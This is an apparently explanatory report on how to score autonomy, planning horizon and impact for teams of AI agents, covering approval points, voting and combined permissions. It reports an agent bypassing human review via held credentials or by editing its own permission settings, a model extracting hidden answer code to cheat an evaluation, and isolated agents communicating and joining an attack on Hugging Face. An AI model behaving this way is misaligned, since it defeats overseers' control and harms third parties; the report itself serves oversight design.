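### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the specialist's user.

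A worker can look closely supervised even when no human is involved. Suppose a planner at L5 directs three workers at L1, which do nothing until the planner tells them to. The members' minimum level is 1 and their average is 2, but no person takes part after the first request, so the system as a whole operates at L5.

Measurements of time can mislead in the same way. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. If a worker agent stops every ten minutes to ask a question and a planner agent answers it, the worker's figure is ten minutes, but the team may run all night without human input.

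Before combining the members' scores, an assessor should restate them to measure independence from humans. Wherever a member must stop for permission, the assessor follows the chain of approval from agent to agent and counts the stop only if the chain ends with a person. The three workers then score 5 because nobody supervises their supervisor, and the minimum, average and maximum are all 5.

The restated score depends on who directs the member, so testing the member alone can't determine it. Safin and Balta (2026) describe a related effect in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. When a developer reassigns a sub-task from a person to a specialised agent, the whole system becomes more autonomous, even though the agent that requested the sub-task may still wait for an answer as it did before.

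Published scales differ on whose involvement makes an agent less autonomous. Lassiter and Bent report that one definition treats autonomy as independence from human intervention and another as independence from user involvement. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), one level covers agents that act only after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", which could include an automated check.

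The software team's scores (planner 4, coder 3, tester 2, deployer 1) need no restating, because they already refer to people.

### Two wirings of the same team

In the first wiring, every release passes from the planner to the coder, the tester and then the deployer. The deployer cannot push a build to the servers until a person approves it. A release needs all four members, so the sufficient-sets formula gives min(4, 3, 2, 1) = 1. This score is right for releases because a person must approve each one, however freely the planner and coder worked.

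In the second wiring, the developer adds a route for urgent fixes that lets the coder publish a change directly if the planner has written a ticket for it. These two members are now enough to publish a change, so the score is min(4, 3) = 3. A person gets involved only if the coder brings them a critical design decision, or if the planner needs a person in unusual circumstances.

| | Every release passes the deployer | Planner and coder can also publish |
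|---|---|---|
| Score from the sufficient sets | 1 | 3 |
| Weakest-link rule | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum rule | 4 | 4 |
| Averaging rule | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The member scores are the same in both columns, so no aggregation rule can be right about both.

The maximum is too high for both wirings because the planner can't publish alone. It needs the deployer in the first wiring and the coder in the second, and both involve people more than the planner does. If the planner could publish by itself, the maximum of 4 would be correct.

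The average matches neither answer, and it changes when members unrelated to releases are added. Adding six agents at level 4 to the first wiring raises the average to 3.4, though a person still checks every release. Adding six date formatters at level 0 to the second wiring lowers it to 1, though the planner and coder can still publish without the deployer.

The two wirings also differ in who decides when a person gets involved. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which are fixed pauses, from escalations, which are pauses the agent initiates. The first wiring has a checkpoint for every release. On the urgent route in the second, the coder has to recognise that a decision is critical, and Feng and colleagues list such recognition as an open problem. If the coder often misses critical decisions, even a score of 3 is too low.

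### The every-route condition

Under the sufficient-sets formula, the weakest-link rule is right exactly when every sufficient set, meaning every set of members that can bring about the action, includes a member with the lowest score, m. If every sufficient set includes such a member, the lowest score in each set is m, so the collective's score is also m. If some sufficient set doesn't, its lowest score is above m, so the collective's score is too.

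For the software team, the approval point must therefore lie on every route to a release. By the same reasoning, the maximum rule is correct exactly when some sufficient set contains only members at the highest level.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent condition to check whether human approvals protect an irreversible action. One approval step is enough if it "dominates" the action, meaning that every path from the start to the action passes through it. If different branches need different kinds of approval, the steps must together form a cut, so that every path crosses one of them. For instance, the developer could keep the urgent route but add a reviewing agent to it at level 1 that also needs a person's approval. Both routes would then include a member at level 1, and the team's score would return to 1.

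*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) shows that if any agent on a chain of calls needs approval for an action, the whole chain needs it, so an agent can't avoid the requirement by delegating. This is the weakest-link rule applied to a single chain, and it doesn't stop the system from taking the same action through another chain where no agent needs approval.

Some routes to publishing a change don't appear in the diagram. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a person may review a change in one place while the agent holds the credential for publishing it, so the agent can publish it without approval. In their design, only a small program that checks for a valid approval holds the credential. To find every route, an assessor should therefore ask which agents can access the credential, as well as which agents the developer intended to do the publishing.

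### Approval covers particular actions

The team's score of 1 in the first wiring applies only to releases. Suppose the planner can also rent cloud servers without asking anyone, and either the coder or the tester can read customer records.

| Action | Who can do it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release software | All four together | 1 |
| Rent servers | The planner alone | 4 |
| Read customer records | The coder or the tester | 3 |

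*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, makes similar distinctions. Its agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without approval, but they need approval to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory. Writing elsewhere is restricted partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings, which could let it take an action without the approval that used to be required.

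People can oversee an agent without approving each action in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking payments and deletions until a person agrees, but lets the agent take recoverable actions without approval and notify the user, who may undo the result. Its examples of recoverable actions include sending an email, though the recipient may read it before anyone can undo it. Under the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent can continue with other tasks while one action awaits approval.

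A separate autonomy score for each consequential action is more useful than a single score for all of a team's actions, which would hide these differences. The highest score across actions would be near the top for almost any team, because most agents can read something without asking. The lowest would be 1 for a team that spends money freely but needs approval for releases. Safin and Balta similarly place a public office's document-sorting system at L5 when it dispatches items confidently and at L4 when it refers them to an expert.

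The scope of the score also explains an apparent conflict with Feng and colleagues' scale. They propose testing an agent with a user on standby, starting with no help and increasing the user's involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. If an assessor tested the first wiring this way, the team would fail until the person began approving releases, and would then get L4. L4 describes the person's role in the whole job, including the planning and coding that nobody checks, while the score of 1 describes control over the final step.

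### When approval is too quick to count

An approval point on every route does little if the person approves everything without reading it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", where frequent prompts lead users to approve by reflex.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, though most of those requests are probably harmless. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and partway through each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

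Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects.

Even so, the decline suggests a problem for teams of agents. If each of four agents sends 15 requests per session, someone supervising all four sees 60, well into the range where testers caught about one dangerous command in twenty. If each agent got its low autonomy score under an attentive supervisor, the team could in practice be more autonomous than any of its members, and the minimum, maximum or average of their scores could not show that. The study didn't involve teams, so it doesn't measure how large this effect would be.

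A slow, careful reviewer may also lack the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, the person who approves a release might see the code but not know that the tester skipped some tests. An assessor could plant faulty builds among real ones, with safeguards to keep the faulty ones off the servers, and measure how many the person stops. If the person stops almost none, the deployer shouldn't keep its score of 1.

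In the same study, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An agent under this check is more autonomous in the sense used here, because fewer of its actions wait for a person, but it may also be safer, so it makes sense to record automated checks separately from the autonomy score. Zheng and colleagues give another reason to ask exactly what a level requires, since the third of their five permission levels lets an action go ahead without human approval if it is reversible or has safeguards to limit the damage.

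### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that beyond a certain level of autonomy, it becomes impossible to assign responsibility properly in some groups of humans and AI agents. Their model might seem to offer a way to score collectives, because it gives each agent an autonomy profile and takes account of the links between agents. The profile has four components:

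- epistemic autonomy, or how far the agent's beliefs are independent of its human supervisor's;
- executive autonomy, or how often it takes actions that the supervisor would be unlikely to choose;
- evaluative autonomy, or how far its goals differ from the supervisor's;
- social autonomy, or how much of its communication it starts itself.

Executive autonomy does not measure whether anyone approves the agent's actions. An unsupervised agent that always does what its supervisor would have done scores 0. Social autonomy is the number of exchanges the agent starts itself, divided by that number plus the number a human directs plus 1. An agent with 30 self-started exchanges and 9 human-directed ones scores 30/(30 + 9 + 1) = 0.75. But a worker that only answers a planner agent has no exchanges of either type, so on a literal reading it scores 0 even if no human is involved.

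Tibebu and Shemtaga also define a collective index. They combine each agent's four components into one number, multiply it by the agent's relative number of outgoing links, and average the results. In their hospital example, the agents' autonomy scores are 0.605, 0.505 and 0.560, their multipliers are 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and the index is 0.376. This is lower than any member's score because the multipliers average 0.67. Three agents that each scored 0.6 and had the same links would get an index of 0.4, so the index violates unanimity.

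The impossibility result concerns feedback loops that include both humans and AI agents. It doesn't use this index, social autonomy or evaluative autonomy. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply executive autonomy by epistemic autonomy, and they call the lowest product Λ. The number of humans and agents in the smallest loop is c.

They require that only those who affect an outcome bear responsibility for it, that nobody's share exceed their ability to foresee it, and that the shares add up to 1. (They also require at least one share to be non-trivial, but the contradiction doesn't depend on this.) For an outcome that only the loop's members affect, they argue that each member can foresee it with probability at most 1 − Λ. The shares can then total at most c(1 − Λ), which is below 1 when

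Λ > 1 − 1/c

In a loop of three members with Λ = 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so at least 0.1 of it belongs to nobody.

The proof makes three main assumptions: each agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an independent one, members can foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it, and the feedback settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the first assumption can hold approximately.

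The limit on foresight looks too strong even under these assumptions. Suppose a release either goes live or doesn't, and only the loop's members affect which happens. The limit applies to both outcomes, so with Λ = 0.7 a member could give each a probability of at most 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition, perhaps on how likely the outcome was to begin with. The tests on 3,000 artificial groups can't settle this because they use the theorem's own formulas, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say the tests check only internal consistency.

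A repaired theorem would still be about responsibility, so its threshold could not serve as an autonomy score. A system with no human in any feedback loop is never above the threshold, no matter how autonomous its agents are. If the person who approves the software team's releases starts sending comments back to the coder, human involvement increases, but the new loop brings the team within the theorem's scope.

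The model is consistent with the structural view that links matter as well as members. With Λ = 0.6, a group is above the threshold if its smallest loop has two members (a threshold of 0.5) and below it if that loop has three (about 0.67). The model gives little support to the weakest-link rule, even though it defines Λ as a minimum. The proof requires a lower bound for the AI agents in the loop, and the lowest product provides one whether or not the least autonomous agent can stop the others.

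## Goal complexity and planning horizon

Goal complexity and planning horizon describe what a team of agents can get done when nobody stops it, while an autonomy score describes where people can stop it. The team can lose part of a goal when one agent hands work to another, but agents that check each other's steps can keep a task going far longer than any of them could alone.

### When one member holds the whole goal

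Suppose a customer asks the software team to make a shop's web pages load faster without spending more on servers. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the planner scores 4 for goal complexity because it can balance many subgoals, and the other three agents score 2. The planner divides the goal into tickets, keeps track of both requirements and rewrites the tickets as results come in. The team is then pursuing a level 4 goal, and the level 2 agents don't lower its score because each only has to finish its own ticket. The maximum rule therefore gives the right score, while the minimum of 2 and the average of 2.5 are too low.

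Adding the members' complexity scores might capture the amount of work in a job, but complexity also depends on how the work is organised. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define task complexity as the number and organisation of the skills and steps a task needs. They borrow three components from Wood (1986): component complexity (how many distinct steps there are), coordinative complexity (how far the steps depend on one another) and dynamic complexity (how uncertain or changeable the situation is). If three agents each do a different six-step part of a job, the steps add up to 18. Three unrelated six-step errands also have 18 steps, but nobody has to fit them together. Wang and colleagues mainly measure the number of steps, because the other two components are hard to estimate from benchmark descriptions.

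Adding the members' scores overestimates what the team can do, even when the scores count steps. Wang and colleagues rate an agent by the highest number of steps at which its success rate still meets a chosen threshold, such as 80%. They call this autonomy, but it is closer to goal complexity as defined here. If three agents each just meet the 80% threshold at six steps and fail independently, together they complete an 18-step job only about 51% of the time (0.8³). For the team to reach 80%, each agent would have to complete its six-step part about 93% of the time.

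### Losing the goal in a handover

The maximum of the members' scores is too high for the system if the planner understands the goal but the other agents see only fragments of it. The planner might write a ticket that says "cache the product pages". The coder does this by renting more memory, the tester confirms that the pages load faster, and the deployer releases the change. Each agent completes its task, but the server bill goes up and the team misses the goal.

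The planner could still rescue the job if it sees the bill and compares it with the original request. If it only writes tickets and never looks at the results, its score of 4 is weak evidence about the team. So an assessor should ask whether some member keeps track of the goal from start to finish, as well as whether some member can understand it. ExxonMobil's C4 and C3 systems differed in a similar way.

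One possible test is to give the team goals it can miss even when every subtask succeeds, and count how often it notices that it has missed them. Ordinary tests of each agent would not reveal these failures, because each agent would have completed its subtask.

### Who divided the goal?

The maximum can also be too low. For example, a system might process mortgage applications with ten agents, each doing one task, such as checking the applicant's income or estimating the value of the house. Each agent pursues a single goal directly, which is level 1. Ordinary code runs the agents in a fixed order and combines their results.

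The system as a whole pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions, which is the definition of level 2. Level 3 requires an agent to break a goal into subgoals, but here the developer did that before the system ran. On a literal reading of the scale, the pipeline therefore scores 2, one level above its highest-scoring member. Adding more agents to the sequence would not raise the score.

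A collective's score should probably reflect what the system can do when its goal or circumstances change, rather than planning its developer did in advance. This is debatable, since a collective includes its connecting code, and one could argue that any plan in the code belongs to the collective too. But the mortgage pipeline can't use its plan for anything else. If a customer asked it to restructure an existing loan, it would still run the same ten checks. A sequence that the developer worked out once and that never varies shouldn't raise the score beyond level 2, but if the code chooses different agents for different applicants, that choice counts.

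A fixed pipeline for committing fraud may well do as much damage as a system that devised the fraud on its own, but the impact score should cover that damage. The assessor could also record how complex the completed jobs are next to the score for what the collective can work out by itself.

The same question comes up when a team divides a task because it is too hard to do all at once. Wang and colleagues recommend splitting a task into simpler subtasks if an agent's success rate on the whole task is below what the user needs, and suggest that a language model could do the splitting. The division counts toward the collective's goal complexity if that model is part of the collective, but not if a person splits up every new task. In that case, the person's involvement should also lower the autonomy score.

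### Steps and working hours

One way to measure planning horizon is to count steps. A system's 50% horizon is then the number of steps it can complete in a row, without a single error, half the time. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, the horizon n satisfies

pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps.

The other common unit is human working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people take to finish each of its tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced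 the measure, put it at around 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3.

Later models soon reached the limits of METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

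In May, METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 12-hour estimate is below that limit, but most of its interval is above 16 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

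*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended ones.

METR stresses that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people with little background on the task, who are more like new hires than experienced staff. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check.

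### Parallel work

An assessor can add hours, unlike levels, but the team may not be able to do a task as long as the total. METR gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that each take an hour. It counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent. If an agent needs an hour for each problem, ten agents working in parallel can finish the set in 100 hours instead of 1,000, but this doesn't make their horizon longer than one agent's.

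METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A second agent can help, but it can't work on the second half of the task while the first agent works on the first half.

Equal differences or ratios in hours also needn't correspond to equal differences in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

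### Three agents with a 1% error rate

The step count allows an exact test of the rules. Suppose three agents each get 99% of steps right, so each has a horizon of 69 steps.

In a relay, each agent takes over where the last one stopped. Every step still has a 99% chance of success, so the team's horizon is also 69. In a vote, all three agents attempt each step and the team accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If a step fails whenever two or more agents are wrong, and their errors are independent, it succeeds with probability

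0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.999702

The horizon is then ln 0.5 / ln 0.999702, or about 2,326 steps. The agents are the same as before, but each step takes three attempts instead of one.

| Arrangement of the three agents | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| Relay | 69 |
| One vote at the end of the task | 69 |
| A vote after every ten steps | 266 |
| A vote on every step, independent errors | 2,326 |
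| A vote on every step, a tenth of each agent's errors shared by all | 558 |
| A vote on every step, half of each agent's errors shared by all | 136 |
| A vote on every step, all errors shared | 69 |

The minimum, maximum and average are 69 in every row. This is right for the relay and for a team whose errors are all shared, but too low by a factor of 34 for independent voting on every step. The sum is 207 in every row, which is wrong in all of them.

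On a 69-step job, each agent has a 50% chance of a correct result. A majority vote of three agents at the end has the same chance, so it gains nothing. Voting on every step works because the team corrects a mistake before it can spoil the rest of the job.

Shared errors also limit the horizon, no matter how many agents vote. If all agents fail together on 0.1% of steps, as in the row where they share a tenth of their errors, the horizon can't exceed about 693 steps.

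Relays have a simple rule of their own when the members differ. If member i has horizon hᵢ and does a share wᵢ of the steps, the team's horizon H is given by

1/H = w₁/h₁ + w₂/h₂ + … + wₙ/hₙ

The system's horizon is a weighted harmonic mean of its members' horizons. For two agents with horizons of 100 and 10 steps that split the work equally, it is about 18, much closer to the weaker agent's horizon than the ordinary average of 55. If the weaker agent does only a tenth of the steps, the system's horizon rises to about 53. The weights depend on how the developer divides the work, so member scores alone aren't enough to calculate the system's horizon.

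The formula assumes that handovers never cause failures. In the relay of three, if each of the two handovers has a 5% chance of ruining the job, the horizon drops from 69 steps to about 59, below every member's own. But a language model tends to become less reliable as the record of its earlier work grows, so a single agent that starts with a 99% success rate per step might not keep that rate for 69 steps. A relay can start each agent with a shorter record.

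Real tasks fit the independence assumption less well. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, when the agent's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting among three copies would not help on the tasks where the agent always fails. Even with many attempts and a perfect way to recognise a right answer, the copies would probably solve only about two-thirds of these tasks.

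### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

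Meyerson and colleagues divided the task as finely as possible, with one agent per move. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Every agent was a call to the same small model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. For each move, the system kept requesting answers until one had come up three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one, roughly), because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

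The system completed all the moves without error. It needed at least three answers per move, so it made more than 3.1 million calls to the model. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they compared, and they estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars.

The requirement for a lead of three votes is much stronger than a majority of three. If a correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the correct answer wins with probability

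1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the horizon is about 670,000 steps, compared with 2,326 for the majority vote. It takes an average of only about 3.06 answers per step, because the first three nearly always agree.

Dividing the task finely also keeps the cost down. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, for a fixed lead and p = 0.99, giving each agent 100 moves at a time multiplies the expected cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 multiplies the cost by about 23,000. Two agents rarely produce the same correct sequence of 1,000 moves, so a vote on such long sequences takes a very long time to settle.

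The errors were close enough to independent for voting to work. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. But a few moves in the full run were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, two wrong answers to the same move were more common than they would be if errors were independent.

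An additive rule does not account for this system's voting. If each agent's score is the one move it has to make, the scores add up to 1,048,575 with or without voting, but without voting the system would have almost no chance of finishing.

### Carrying out a plan and making one

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They distinguish "insight" (coming up with a plan) from "execution" (following it) and say their experiment tests only execution. No agent had to think beyond the next move. Each step was easy to state, had one correct answer under the strategy, and looked much like every other step. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the system would resemble the mortgage pipeline, with many agents at level 1 that together reach level 2.

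The two units of planning horizon also differ greatly for this puzzle. At one move per second, a person would need about 291 hours to move the disks by hand, or seven weeks of eight-hour days, but a programmer could write a short program to do it in minutes. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code could solve the puzzle, but say they chose it to study how models cope with many steps. That is a fair reason, but we can learn very little about METR's horizon in hours from a million steps of this puzzle.

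Carrying out a long task is different from the long-term planning that Chan and colleagues count toward agency, and METR's measure mixes the two. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reliability helps an agent carry out a plan, but adapting to a mistake may require changing the plan.

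A simple way to tell whether a team can plan or only execute is to change the task partway through. If a developer blocked one of the pegs and added another, the strategy in the agents' instructions might no longer work. A team that could only execute would keep voting confidently for moves that no longer help, while a team that could plan would look for a new strategy. Voting may also be much less useful for choosing a strategy than for carrying one out, because good strategies can differ completely and the most common answer may not be the best.

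Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which agents divide the task themselves. Some agents split a task into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposed splits, and others solve the smallest pieces or vote on how to combine the solutions. The researchers report promising results for multiplying large numbers. Multiplication is still a well-defined problem with a known answer, but this version would deserve more credit for goal complexity because the collective decides how to split the task.

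METR's November update suggests that judgement remains harder for models than execution. Newsroom America describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and another in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If every member of a team has the same weakness in judgement, a vote among them will probably reproduce it.

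### Long tasks outside the laboratory

Companies have started to report how well agents handle long tasks in-house. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the company's own research. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from an estimated 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says that agents completed these tasks on their own, but that people remain central to its research.

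The 50% horizon for this work was thus near or a little below two to four hours, much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on real internal work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from METR's human completion times, since a specialist who knows the project can finish much faster than a newcomer.

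For ten identical agents, the additive rule gives a score only ten times that of the minimum rule. So if Naam is even roughly right, the choice of tasks for scoring the members can matter more than the choice between these two rules.

These figures measure how well agents do on tasks of a given length. They don't compare a team with its own members, so we can't use them to work out how much teamwork lengthens a horizon. METR's original tasks didn't require agents to deal with other autonomous agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warning that coordinating or competing with others would probably make tasks harder. A member's time horizon may therefore overstate how well it will do in a team, even before accounting for the team's structure.

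### Rules for the two dimensions

The best rule for goal complexity is to take the highest score among the members that have the whole goal, can divide it and can see the results. If no member meets all three conditions, the assessor should score what the members and the connecting code can do together when the goal changes, without counting any division of the goal that a person supplied.

A system's score for planning far ahead is the same restricted maximum of its members' scores. Planning horizons don't add up, so ten agents that each plan a week ahead don't make a system that plans ten weeks ahead. One agent that can foresee the consequences of a decision months later is enough, if it directs the others and they can carry out its plan.

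The assessor needs a different calculation for how long the team can keep executing a plan. The weighted harmonic mean works for a relay with independent errors and reliable handovers. The minimum, maximum and average all work for identical agents whose errors are all shared. For a team that checks its work, the assessor needs to know how often it checks and how often its members make the same mistake. The rate of shared mistakes can be estimated by having two copies of an agent attempt the same sample of steps, as in Meyerson and colleagues' trial, but the sample has to be large. Even if at least one copy gets each of 10,000 steps right, the rate of shared errors could still be as high as about 0.03%, which would limit the team to roughly 2,300 steps.

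## Impact and the reach of combined permissions

A team's impact is what it can change in the world, however simple its goals or short its plans. The word has at least three meanings, and each calls for a different aggregation rule:

- volume, or how much the team does, such as the money it moves or the messages it sends;
- reach, or which systems it can change;
- worst possible harm, or how bad an outcome it could bring about.

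An agent can score high on one of volume, reach and severity of harm, and low on the others. A newsletter agent that sends a million emails a day has a high volume but may reach only one mailing system. An agent that can restart any server in a company has a wide reach, even if it does so only twice a year. An agent that can open a dam's floodgates has a low volume and a narrow reach, but it could do severe harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix gives each agent a single level, so it can't show these differences.

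### Volume

Volume adds up when members act on separate things. If three agents can issue refunds of $2,000, $3,000 and $5,000 a day from separate accounts, together they can pay out $10,000 a day.

The sum is too high if the accounts share a limit. If all three draw on one fund that releases $6,000 a day, the team can pay out only $6,000. The sum can also count the same money twice. One agent might move $5,000 from a customer's account to a holding account, and another might then send it to a supplier. The team has made $10,000 of transfers, but the customer is only $5,000 poorer, so the assessor has to decide which figure to measure.

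The sum is too low if one member can raise another's limit. An agent that only approves spending limits moves no money, so it adds nothing to the total. But it could let the $2,000 agent pay out $50,000.

### Reach

Suppose one agent can change systems A, B and C, and another can change B, C and D. Each agent scores 3, and together they can change four systems. The sum of their scores is 6, which counts B and C twice. The maximum is 3, which leaves out a system that only one of them can change. The correct score is the size of the union of the two sets, which is the sum minus the overlap. The overlap can't be calculated from the members' scores alone. Two agents that each score 3 could reach three systems together if their permissions are identical, or six if they have none in common. The maximum and the sum are therefore the lower and upper limits of the team's reach.

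This problem is easier to fix than the ones with autonomy. The assessor knew which systems each agent could change but recorded only a number. If they keep the list, they can calculate the union exactly. The list also helps because a count gives equal weight to a payroll system and a test server, and the count changes if someone counts a database as forty tables instead of one system. An assessor who wants a number could give each system a weight and add up the weights of the systems in the union.

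The maximum of the members' scores is exact under some ways of delegating work. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a scheme in which software outside the language model narrows permissions at every hand-off. A sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role allow. Muruaga proves that the resources a sub-agent can affect are always among those its parent can affect, so adding sub-agents can't extend the team's reach, though it may increase the volume of its work. For example, if an orchestrator can change systems A, B, C and D, and its sub-agents can change {A, B} and {B, C}, the whole team can still change only those four systems.

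The proof also requires sub-agents to share a risk budget with their parent, so that a new sub-agent doesn't start with a fresh budget. It doesn't cover a sub-agent that brings its own credentials, such as one that another company runs.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

A union of systems is enough when each change needs only one member's permissions, but some outcomes need the permissions of several members. Suppose one agent can read confidential customer records but can't send anything outside the company, and another can publish on the company's website but can't read the records. Neither can disclose the records alone, so both score 0 for disclosure. If the first agent can pass the records to the second, together they can disclose all of them.

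This pair's scores add up to 0, as they did for the agents that could only write or only run programs. Any rule that uses only the members' scores and gives this pair a higher score would give the same score to two agents that can only read, even though they can't disclose anything.

Muruaga describes the same danger in a single agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email. It can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Giving the two permissions to separate agents helps only if the documents can't get from one agent to the other. Either way, each agent would pass a check of its own permissions.

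Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version. Each agent has a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities produce others, such as "u₁ and u₂ together give f". A set is safe if no chain of these rules leads from it to a forbidden capability. If f is forbidden, {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

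To test a team, Spera lists the smallest unsafe sets of capabilities and checks whether the team's pooled capabilities contain any of them. This list resembles the list of sufficient sets from reliability theory, with capabilities in place of agents. The test correctly flags the reader and the publisher when they can communicate. But it doesn't account for links between agents, so it also flags them when they run on separate networks and can't exchange anything.

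An assessor who gives the pair a 0 because the two agents have no link assumes that they will never find one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated in a way their designers had not intended, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

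The highest member score is therefore only a starting point for estimating the worst harm a team could do, as it is in NIST's high water mark. A team can do at least as much harm as its most dangerous member, provided that member keeps its permissions when it joins.

### How often do agents leak in combination?

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this with language models in 119 artificial scenarios. Each scenario split the data so that no agent could work out the sensitive fact alone. For example, one agent had the names that matched customer IDs, another had each customer's purchases, and a third had insurance claims. A questioner who combined their answers could infer that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one.

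In the basic version, the agents' main protection was to reason step by step before answering. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so these results are close to the upper limit of what such a questioner could extract. An attacker who had to work out the plan would probably do worse.

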